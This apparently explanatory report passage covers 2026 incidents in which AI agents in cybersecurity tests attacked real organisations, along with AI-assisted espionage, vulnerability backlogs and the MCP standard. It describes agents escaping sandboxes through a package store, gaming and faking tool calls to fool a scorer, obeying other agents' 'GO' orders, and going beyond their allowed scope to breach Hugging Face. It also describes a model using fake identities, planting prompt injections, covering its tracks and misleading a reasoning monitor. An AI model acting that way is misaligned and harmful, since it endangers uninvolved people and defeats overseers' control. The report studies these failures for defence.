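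These anecdotes don't give a failure rate, because people post about disasters and not about uneventful sessions. Zhong and colleagues collected 97 reports about Claude Code and 37 about Cursor, but we can't tell which is safer without knowing how much people used each product. The companies that run agents are better placed to measure failure rates. Anthropic has published one comparison, in which 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, against 2.4% of sessions with its automated reviewer. Both groups came from sessions that Anthropic's safety system had already flagged, so the rates in ordinary use, which the company hasn't published, are probably much lower.

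## Test agents that broke into real organisations in 2026

The agents that deleted databases used access somebody had given them or left within reach. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed that agents had gone further, attacking organisations and people unconnected to their tasks.

All three cases arose in cybersecurity tests. To learn how much damage a model could do in the wrong hands, testers ask it to break into practice systems, typically to retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag. They usually switch off the filters that stop customers from using the model for hacking, so the safety of everyone outside the test depends largely on the test environment.

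### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI's case centred on ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks. In each task, the agent gets a program with a known flaw and must exploit it to get the flag. The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could install software through Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted internally. The store could reach the internet, and agents learned to trick it into making requests for them, which made it a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler.

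In its technical report, OpenAI traces the trouble to May, when agents in training were given tasks they couldn't finish. These early tasks had nothing to do with hacking. On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using Google Drive files it couldn't open, so it tried to break into the package store to get them. On 12 May another agent needed a protein database and left a note in the store asking other agents for a copy. Other agents found such notes and wrote their own, which turned the store into a message board. By 26 May agents had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet. Around that time a team at OpenAI noticed the message board and some of the forbidden internet access.

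On 26 June agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the store. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day, and responders traced it to the test and its message board. On-call staff decided the test didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the store. The security team found an administrator-level break-in, took the store offline and rebuilt it, which also erased the messages. But the people leading that response didn't know about the message board or its significance. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

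By the next day agents were back on the internet and had started a new message board. On 10 July one of them found working credentials exposed on the public internet for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 11 July agents used these credentials and unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run their own commands there. By 13 July they had run code on 41 of the company's dataset-processing workers, taken full control of at least one machine, collected credentials for other internal systems, and copied four private code repositories and some private data. They also broke into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and used it as a base.

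Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI began to investigate its agents only after another alarm on 19 July, the same day the agents gained administrator control of one of its research clusters. It found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files on 20 July. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July, about eight weeks after a team inside the company first saw the message board.

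### Why hundreds of agents joined the attack

A review by METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 of them joined the attack, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's own report doesn't say how many agents took part, but the company called the figure accurate, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

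Impossible tasks were a large part of the cause. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The reviewers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. The agents had also read the ExploitGym paper, which led them to expect that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. They then spent most of their effort learning how to fool this scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about it.

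OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flag they already had and passed without the attack.

Many agents wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task. One wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." A few agents refused to join the attack, and one vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data. But over 90% of the agents active on the board during the attack took part in it. The reviewers found only a handful that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

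The agents also took orders from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused because its instructions didn't cover attacking Hugging Face. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and continued. This resembles prompt injection without an outside attacker, since the agent followed text from a party that had no authority over it.

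About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round a broken task by improper means, and that this behaviour became more common during one of the research model's training runs.

### Limits of the outside review

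Forlini reports that OpenAI asked the reviewers to look only at 7 to 13 July. The reviewers, Wijk and colleagues, say the agreed period began on 26 June, but nearly all their data came from 7 July onwards. The review did not cover the earlier events in training, the attack on OpenAI's own systems or the quality of the company's response, so it can't show whether OpenAI should have stopped the test in June.

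The reviewers spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. The company could remove non-public information from their report, but they say the text notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. The amount of material was a harder problem: they had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. Sol was one of the two models in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues say they can't rule out that it misled them. About 7% of the transcripts also contained tool calls that agents had faked, apparently as small experiments in deceiving the scorer.

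The number of agents is probably reliable, because it is based on message records that the reviewers could check against the transcripts. The reviewers' account of the agents' motives depends more on Sol's reading, so it deserves less confidence. Forlini adds that OpenAI didn't publish the agents' prompt. The reviewers say the prompt told the agents to use only the intended flaw.

### What OpenAI's production safeguards would have done

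After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model breaks into infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The company found that this tendency can drop more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the public ChatGPT's harness and standing instructions. In its technical report, OpenAI also gives a similar figure for Codex and calls the experiments preliminary.

This large effect suggests that released products are much safer than the agents in the test. But it is only a change in how agents tend to behave, and the instructions that help produce it don't enforce anything. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and it took only one to find the credentials and post them for the rest. With that many agents, a rare failure can still happen somewhere, and a message board can spread it to the others. So a hundredfold drop in the tendency could reduce the number of attackers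 by much more or much less than a hundredfold.

OpenAI also ran some of the records through safeguards that hadn't been active at the time. Its automated reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. Its current monitoring of the models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI had already studied this attack closely, so both results are weaker evidence of how the same tools would handle a new attack.

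The company removed Artifactory from its research environment, locked away the research model and paused one type of training on its latest models intended for release. In late August, its largest planned training run of that type was still on hold. The company now requires monitoring of the written reasoning of models at least as capable as Sol whenever they use tools in that training or in tests. After the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Had that rule applied in June, those who wanted to keep the test running would have had to show that the alarm was false.

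### Anthropic's models and three organisations

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations.

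All six runs used exercises from an outside testing company, Irregular. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the internet open. Unlike OpenAI's agents, Claude therefore didn't have to break out of anything. The prompt also didn't limit where Claude could look for the flag.

A different model attacked each organisation, and the three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real.

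Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company that had the same name as a real one. In four runs it attacked the real company, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In every run it eventually recognised that the system was real, but that never led it to stop. In two runs it argued that the company must be part of the exercise.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, expecting its fictional target to install it. It needed an email address to register and a phone number to get the email address. It tried to find money to pay for a phone number, then found a free email provider it could use. Early in the run it noted that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it later convinced itself again that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems correctly gave the year as 2026. The package was available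 for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

The third model, an unreleased research model, couldn't reach its fictional target and scanned about 9,000 other targets. It broke into one company's application, then found that the machine belonged to a cloud account unconnected to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

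Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July, the day it began the review, and had identified the three cases by the next day. The earliest dated from April. The two organisations it initially reached had not noticed the attacks.

### Anthropic's change of view in September

In July, Anthropic judged these cases to be closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (how reliably a model acts as its developers intend). It was also somewhat reassured that the newest model had stopped on its own. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) largely reverses that judgement.

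By then the company had found a fourth case, from January, in records its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. This brought the total to seven runs. A much wider search, which started from 481 million transcripts, found nothing else as serious.

Researchers restarted the models partway through the original runs and changed the evidence to test what the models had been responding to. Clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but didn't meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model kept attacking in most of the reruns, so it may have stopped in the original run by chance.

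In another experiment, copies of Mythos 5 were given individual results from the run without the rest of the run's history. They were much more likely to identify a system as real than Mythos 5 had been during the attack. Pursuing the task seems to have distorted how Mythos 5 interpreted the evidence. Anthropic calls this "biased reasoning" and pairs it with "recklessness", a willingness to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also admits that in July it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed.

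Anthropic's correction is more credible because the July version suited its interests. The company has also signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. These terms are much broader than those of the OpenAI review.

### The AI Security Institute's open internet test

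AISI gave its agents internet access because a human attacker would have it. It ran seven models on two simulated networks, 122 times in total. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in ten of those runs, between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the change, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent files to real people and planted instructions where other people's AI coding tools might follow them, a technique known as prompt injection.

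None of this worked. The maintainer refused the code, and a suspicious member of the public opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI has found no resulting harm, though it says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant.

AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic through general network monitoring on the morning of 28 July, up to three days after the activity began. Staff stopped every run within an hour, but nobody had been watching the test itself as it ran. The first of these actions took place four days after OpenAI's disclosure, when Anthropic had already stopped its own cyber tests. AISI admits that it had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier, weaker models and didn't reconsider quickly enough.

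It now requires testers to justify internet access each time, and is adding live monitoring and checks that each task has a permitted solution. It has also scanned around 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

### The October follow-ups

In October, AISI and Anthropic published separate studies of Mythos 5's behaviour in this test. AISI's study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), recreated the test as a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. In one version of the simulation, telling it that the target was a real person with no part in the test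 didn't reduce its attacks (AISI, 2026). The researchers found similar results in models from other developers, though Mythos 5 was the worst.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines the nine of 43 runs in which Mythos 5 went beyond the test. It calls the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic's September assessment of the earlier cases was less harsh and reported no attempt to hide evidence.

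Newer Claude models attacked less often in these recreations, but they also more often wrote that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. If it is mostly awareness, the newer models might behave worse in real use than in tests. A simulation has trouble settling this, because a model would be right to suspect that it was being tested.

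### Comparing the three cases

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Isolation** | No direct internet access; agents got out through flaws in a package store | Intended to be closed, but a misconfiguration left the internet open | Internet open on purpose; no agent escaped the sandbox |
| **Safeguards switched off or missing** | Cyber filters, production instructions, automated reviewer, monitoring of reasoning | Cyber filters and misuse monitoring | Cyber filters; no live monitoring of the test |
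| **What the models' reasoning indicated** | Many recognised that Hugging Face was real and outside their task | Opus 4.7: real, but part of the exercise. Mythos 5: simulated. Research model: simulated, then real | Mixed; Mythos 5 often treated its targets as simulated |
| **Who detected it, and when** | Hugging Face, which disclosed it on 16 July; OpenAI made the connection on 20 July | Anthropic, in a review of old runs on 23–24 July; fourth case in August | AISI's security team, on 28 July |
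| **Harm** | Control of some Hugging Face systems; private code, data and credentials taken | Unauthorised access to real systems; credentials and data taken; malicious package ran on 15 systems | Attempts failed; no resulting harm found |

Anthropic's and AISI's failure rates are barely comparable. Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, while AISI's ten in 122 is about one in twelve, which would make AISI's test look some two thousand times as dangerous. But all of AISI's runs had an open internet connection, whereas Anthropic counted all the runs in which Claude could have obtained one. AISI also included failed attempts, while Anthropic counted only cases where a model got into somebody's systems. The models and tasks also differed, and Anthropic's automated search missed at least one case.

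OpenAI's 700 agents don't fit on the same scale, because most of them joined an attack that others had already started. Their behaviour is closer to one group failure than to 700 separate ones.

AISI's 19 actions have the same problem. Most came from one sustained effort by a single agent. Inventing a person, opening an account in that person's name and writing to a maintainer from it may count as several actions, but all follow from one decision. Even the ten runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. The count of 19 fairly describes how much happened, but it can't be used to estimate how often agents do this.

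Comparing models within AISI's test is somewhat safer because they faced similar conditions. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%). This suggests a real difference between the models, though the shared accounts make its size hard to estimate.

### Faulty tests or misaligned models

Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind these events. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, points out that although the tests failed in different ways, nobody was monitoring any of them properly. The security firm Recorded Future reaches a similar verdict on OpenAI in *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*.

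There are good reasons for this view. The agents had been told to break into systems. Anthropic's models had been wrongly told that they couldn't reach the real world, and neither Anthropic nor AISI had clearly ruled out the actions that followed. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four of its cases. Scientific American describes a similar incident at Meta, where a testing error gave internet access to a model, which then exploited a flaw at another company.

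Faulty tests explain how the agents could reach real targets better than they explain why the agents kept going. OpenAI's agents had been told which flaw to use and often acknowledged that they were going beyond what the test allowed. Some of AISI's prompts wrongly implied that the task had no permitted solution, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed. Mythos 5 barely changed its behaviour when Anthropic's researchers gave it better evidence that its targets were real.

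The choice of model also made a large difference under the same conditions, which suggests that the set-up doesn't fully explain the harmful behaviour. When Anthropic recreated the PyPI case as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models acted harmfully only after writing, correctly, that they were in a simulation, so the 30% may overstate how often they would harm real targets.

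Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, finds it telling that several developers have the same problem despite strong commercial reasons to fix it. He thinks researchers don't yet know whether this behaviour is inevitable.

These models could be misaligned without having secret plans. Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task in any of its cases, so they are closer to the case of the overeager agent that deletes too many branches. OpenAI's agents are harder to classify. Some gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn how the scorer worked, and one wrote that it had "diverged" from its task to work for the swarm. They were still helping one another cheat on the same test, but nobody had assigned them that shared goal.

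Both explanations are needed, and they call for different fixes. Better isolation and monitoring would have protected outsiders even from badly behaved models, and laboratories can introduce these protections now. Training has to address what a model does when those protections fail, and the newer models' results suggest that training is helping but hasn't solved the problem.

### What carries over to ordinary use

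These rates don't apply to ordinary deployments, because most people don't ask their agents to hack anything and commercial products have safeguards that the tests lacked. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use and says that the cyber filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked its three main cases. AISI sees no clear sign of similar activity outside tests. However, Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers to invited organisations for defensive security work, doesn't have Fable 5's filters, according to iTnews.

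Agents also look for ways round obstacles in tasks unrelated to hacking. OpenAI's first warning involved a spreadsheet. Another agent in training had to publish a post with a particular time on it, found no setting for the time, and took over the machine to change it. The PocketOS agent, which ran on a released model in a commercial product, reacted to a failed login in much the same way. Missing files and broken logins are common in office work, so users would do well to tell agents that they may stop and report a problem. OpenAI is now training its models to do this.

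Other companies that run coding agents may have the same weakness that let OpenAI's agents out. An internal package store is a sensible way to let agents install software without giving them direct internet access, but any service that agents can reach and that can itself reach the internet is effectively part of the sandbox's boundary. OpenAI had treated the store as a convenience, and now applies separate network limits around both the sandbox and the services the sandbox depends on.

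The automated reviewer that approves actions in Claude Code would have blocked two of Anthropic's three main cases. A newer monitor that reads models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because it accepted the model's mistaken conclusion that everything was simulated. A monitor that judges actions without relying on the agent's explanation should be harder to mislead. Anthropic says its new live monitors, which can block actions, reliably catch these behaviours.

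An alarm also needs someone with the authority and the inclination to act on it. OpenAI's tools detected the activity two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, and staff let the test continue. Smaller companies that deploy agents are unlikely to have more people watching than OpenAI did. (The European Commission's response to these cases is a matter of EU law, and criminals' deliberate use of agents is a separate problem.)

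The people affected by these tests had not agreed to them. Two of the organisations that Claude broke into learned of the break-in from Anthropic. The open-source maintainer could not have known that the people pressing for approval were all one agent in a government test. The ordinary practice of reading a stranger's code before accepting it protected the maintainer.

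## Attackers' use of agents and the backlog of unfixed software flaws

The agents in the summer's tests attacked outsiders without their testers' approval, whereas spies and criminals order such attacks. When an attacker controls the agent, the victim's safety depends largely on running software without flaws that the attacker knows about, and agents now find flaws much faster than people fix them.

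### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. Over the next ten days it banned the accounts it identified, and it alerted the authorities.

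Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, such as looking for weaknesses, writing code to exploit them and sorting the stolen data by value. People chose the targets and decided when to move from looking around to breaking in, whether to use stolen credentials on further systems, and what data to take. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the break-in. The 80–90% estimate therefore measures how much labour the group saved, and we can infer little from it about who was in charge.

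Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, claiming to have credentials that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery. The operators had to check everything it told them, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. That obstacle has probably shrunk since then, because models have improved a great deal.

Critics objected that the report contains none of the technical traces, such as internet addresses and file fingerprints, that security companies usually publish so that others can look for the same intruders. Without them, outsiders can't check who was responsible or how much Claude did. Anthropic also had a commercial interest, because the report recommends AI for defence. The criticism is fair, but it weakens the claim of a link to China more than the claims about what Claude did, because Anthropic could observe its own model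 directly and the report gives almost no evidence for the link.

Anthropic also concluded that less experienced groups could now carry out attacks like this. The case only weakly supports this conclusion, because Anthropic described the group as well resourced and professionally coordinated. It does show that agents can save skilled attackers a lot of work.

Evidence about less sophisticated attackers came in May 2026, when Google announced the first zero-day exploit that it believed attackers had developed with AI. A zero-day exploit is a working attack on a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. A criminal group had planned to use this one widely against a popular open-source administration tool. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Google recognised the AI's work partly from a severity score that the model had made up, and that the group's errors probably made the attack fail.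 The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit* adds that state-backed groups from China, North Korea and Russia were using AI to research flaws.

In these cases, AI helped people prepare attacks, so they are evidence of wider use but not of greater autonomy than in 2025. Malpedia's catalogue entry for the 2025 campaign lists a September 2026 Anthropic report on misuse under 37 groups, some of which may not have been hacking.

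### From discovery to installed fix

To fix a software flaw, someone has to find it and report it to the software's maintainers, who write and release a fix. Every user then has to install the fix, and attackers can keep exploiting the flaw against anyone who hasn't.

Agents have sped up the first step, finding flaws, the most. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, uses its Mythos models to search for flaws in important software. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counted 37,966 possible flaws in open-source projects by 2 November. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of these and confirmed 94.2% of those they checked. Anthropic says this human checking is the step that limits the pace.

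People who find a flaw usually report it privately and publish it after a deadline, so that the maintainers have time to fix it first. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the company's deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting in January 2027. Anthropic argues that a flaw one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another, so it may not stay secret for 90 days.

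Agents can draft a fix quickly, but a maintainer still has to check that it works and doesn't break anything else. Installing it is harder to speed up because companies often test updates first. Meanwhile, a released fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Google thinks attackers may be using AI to compare software versions and turn published fixes into attacks, according to Greig's (2026) article in The Record about Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026).

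Google's example is a flaw in BeyondTrust's software that a research agent found on its own. Within four days of the flaw's disclosure, Google saw one group of attackers using it, and five more groups were using it by the end of the week. That was unusually fast. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites figures from the security firm VulnCheck showing that the median time from publication to first attack was 120 days in 2025 and 80 days in the first half of 2026.

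### The counts for 2026

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue lists publicly recorded software flaws. Its total for 2026 passed 100,000 in mid-November. VulnCheck had counted 100,222 by 13 November, according to Cornelißen. Another tally stood at 97,664 the next morning, about twice its figure of 48,150 for all of 2025. In late September, experts had expected only 96,000 by the end of the year. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, takes the passing of 100,000 as a reason to stop ranking flaws by severity alone.

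A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the increase to AI. But the numbers were already rising, and some of this year's growth comes from a few vendors with many entries. The total also counts flaws as they are discovered, and many had probably been in the software for years, so a doubled total doesn't mean that software has become twice as flawed.

Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, exceeding its previous record for a full year, 1,261 in 2020 (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*). It fixed another 1,093 in November, bringing the total for the year to over 5,100 (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*). A year earlier, the company was averaging about 100 a month.

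Open-source projects have had more trouble keeping up. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) critically reviews the ledger in which Anthropic tracks the flaws its models find. Citing that review, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that 217 flaws were marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers were not.

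Anthropic's dashboard shows 629 fixes for the same date. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that this figure includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, while only 217 have the status "fixed" in the ledger. He also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ends its review by advertising its own products. About 4% of the reported flaws have a fix by VulnCheck's count, and about 12% by Anthropic's.

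Both percentages make the maintainers look slower than they are, because many of the reports were recent. VulnCheck's September review found 2,096 flaws that had been reported but not fixed, so more than half of the 4,866 in November must have been added since. Many maintainers had probably not yet had their full 90 days.

### How a backlog grows

Suppose a small project with no backlog receives ten valid reports a month, and its volunteers can fix ten. Then agents double the number of reports. The table shows what happens over a year, depending on how much the volunteers can increase their output. The numbers are invented.

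| Reports a month | Fixes a month | Open after 12 months | Wait for a new report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | None |
| 20 | 10 | 120 | 12 months |
| 20 | 15 | 60 | 4 months |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | None |

The backlog grows each month by the number of reports minus the number of fixes, and the wait is the backlog divided by the monthly fixes. Volunteers who raise their output by half still fall further behind every month. If they stay at ten fixes a month for the first year, doubling to 20 after that only stops the backlog from growing. Clearing it during the second year would take 30 fixes a month, three times their original rate.

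Something similar has happened with Anthropic's reports. On 22 May the dashboard listed 1,596 reported flaws, of which maintainers had patched 97, according to the text that Openwall (2026) quotes. By 2 November it listed 5,087, with 629 patched, so the number still open had nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Over those 164 days, the dashboard added about 21 reported flaws a day and about three patches. However, some of the open reports don't describe real flaws, and maintainers will decide that some of the real ones aren't worth fixing.

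### A steady share of a doubled total

VulnCheck finds that attackers exploit about 1.4% of software flaws, and this share has stayed roughly the same as the total has grown. If the share stays constant, the number of exploited flaws doubles when the total doubles. At 1.4%, attackers would have exploited about 670 of the 48,150 flaws of 2025, or fewer than two a day. By mid-November 2026, VulnCheck had already listed 1,363 exploited flaws for that year, or about four a day.

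Google counts far fewer exploited flaws, but its count is also rising. It found 141 in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two-thirds. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, reports that Google puts the growth at almost 100%, presumably compared with the same months of 2025.

The flaws that AI finds may be less dangerous than average. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, quotes a VulnCheck researcher as saying that AI was helping research more than attacks. By November, attackers had exploited two of the 442 catalogued flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic, compared with about six expected at the average rate. These numbers are small, and attackers have had little time to exploit the newest flaws.

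A share of 1.4% means that attackers use about one in every 70 flaws. If defenders could tell which ones, they could cope with the doubling much more easily. A security manager quoted by Krebs recommends starting with the 26 Microsoft flaws that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had listed as exploited in 2026, out of more than 4,000 that Microsoft had fixed by then.

Rules that CISA issued in June require federal agencies to consider not only this list but also whether the affected system is reachable from the internet, whether an attack could be automated and how much control it would give the attacker. In the worst cases, agencies have three days to install the fix. Prioritizing flaws this way is a sensible use of limited staff, but it can't identify every flaw that attackers will choose next, and the share could rise above 1.4% if attacks become cheaper.

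### Fixes and proofs written by agents

Microsoft's figures are the best evidence in the defenders' favor, because they show that repairs can increase more than tenfold in a year. The company credits AI with helping to fix flaws as well as find them. In an early update on Glasswing, Anthropic reported that Palo Alto Networks, a security company, had put over five times the usual number of fixes into one release, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. The ledger covers only open-source software, so it misses the repairs that such companies make to their own products.

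Anthropic sends a proposed fix with its reports where it can. Agents can also write computer-checked proofs that rule out a whole class of flaws in a program in advance, although only for the properties that somebody has specified.

The backlog may also depend on how carefully the finder checks before reporting. Cornelißen runs a small AI search for flaws that verifies each one and sends the maintainer evidence that it is real. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and 80% now have a fix. These are his own figures, and a search of that size is much easier to check by hand than Anthropic's. Still, the result suggests maintainers can deal with AI-found flaws when the reports are good and don't all arrive at once.

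In the long run, defenders could have the advantage, because attackers can't use a flaw that everyone has patched. The danger is greatest before then, while agents are finding years of old mistakes and many users haven't installed the fixes. Microsoft can assign paid staff to the problem, but much of the open-source software that companies rely on has only a few volunteers to fix it.

### Who does the repair work

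Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, had received 45 reports from Anthropic by early November. Of the 34 covered in VulnCheck's review, the curl project had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low in severity, and not yet assessed the other nine. In May, Stenberg had spent hours checking five supposedly confirmed findings, only one of which proved to be a real flaw, and a minor one.

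The result differs from Anthropic's 94.2% partly because the two are defined differently. Anthropic's figure covers only findings that the outside firms had reviewed, and it counts duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix as correct. One project's experience also can't show how accurate the reports are elsewhere. To get round its shortage of reviewers, Anthropic now offers maintainers a free scanning service, and it has sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to projects that asked for them. The maintainers of those projects, who are often unpaid, now have to separate real flaws from false alarms, which firms engaged by Anthropic did before.

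The number of duplicates in the ledger rose from two to almost 1,700 in two months. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of the company's own findings, so the rise mainly reflects Anthropic counting the same flaws more than once. VulnCheck also criticises the rise, which it sees as a sign that other people are finding the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. That definition doesn't support this reading, but Anthropic does say elsewhere that independent rediscovery is becoming more common.

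Since 26 October, curl has accepted private reports only for the two highest severity levels. Everything else goes on its public issue page, where more people can help assess and fix it, though attackers can read it too. Over 90% of the reports it received in recent years fell below those two levels.

Companies' security teams also have more work, because they have to test and install many more updates than before. But they are paid for it and can choose what to do first. Anthropic acknowledges that its shorter deadlines will put more pressure on maintainers from January. It promises to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it a large number of reports, and eligible maintainers can apply for six months of free access to Claude.

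## Technical standards for agents: the Model Context Protocol and NIST's programme

If a technical standard is well designed and people follow it, it can remove a weakness from thousands of products that would otherwise have to be repaired one at a time. For agents, the most important standard so far is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting them to outside tools. The main US effort is at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency whose security guidance many companies follow. It began a programme on agent security in January 2026.

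### How a purchase travels through MCP

Developers used to write a separate connection for every data source they wanted an AI product to reach. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) offered a single open standard instead. The project's introduction, Model Context Protocol (2026), compares the standard to a USB-C port.

For example, a customer named Maria might ask her agent to buy running shoes for no more than $120. The shop runs an MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents. Maria's agent includes an MCP client, which connects to servers. The client requests the shop's list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it needs. The harness copies this information into the prompt so that the model can choose among the tools.

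When the model makes a tool call to search for shoes, the client sends the call to the shop's server, which runs the search and returns the results. A second call places the order. *Explaining MCP* (Rijo, 2026) describes assistants that use the same process to read reports on advertising campaigns.

The first version, released in November 2024, specified the messages but not authorization, meaning the rules for deciding who may use a server and on whose behalf. Clients and servers could make their own arrangements. The specification included principles, such as getting the user's consent before running a tool, but stated that the protocol couldn't enforce them. The lack of authorization rules was tolerable for a server on a developer's own laptop, since anyone who could start it already had access to the machine. But a remote server that takes orders for a shop has to know whose account to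 charge. Builders of remote servers therefore had to devise their own logins, and a permanent key was often the quickest solution.

### Five versions in twenty months

Later versions filled much of this gap with OAuth, an existing standard that lets people give a program limited access to an account through a token instead of their password.

| Version | Main change to authorization |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No rules yet |
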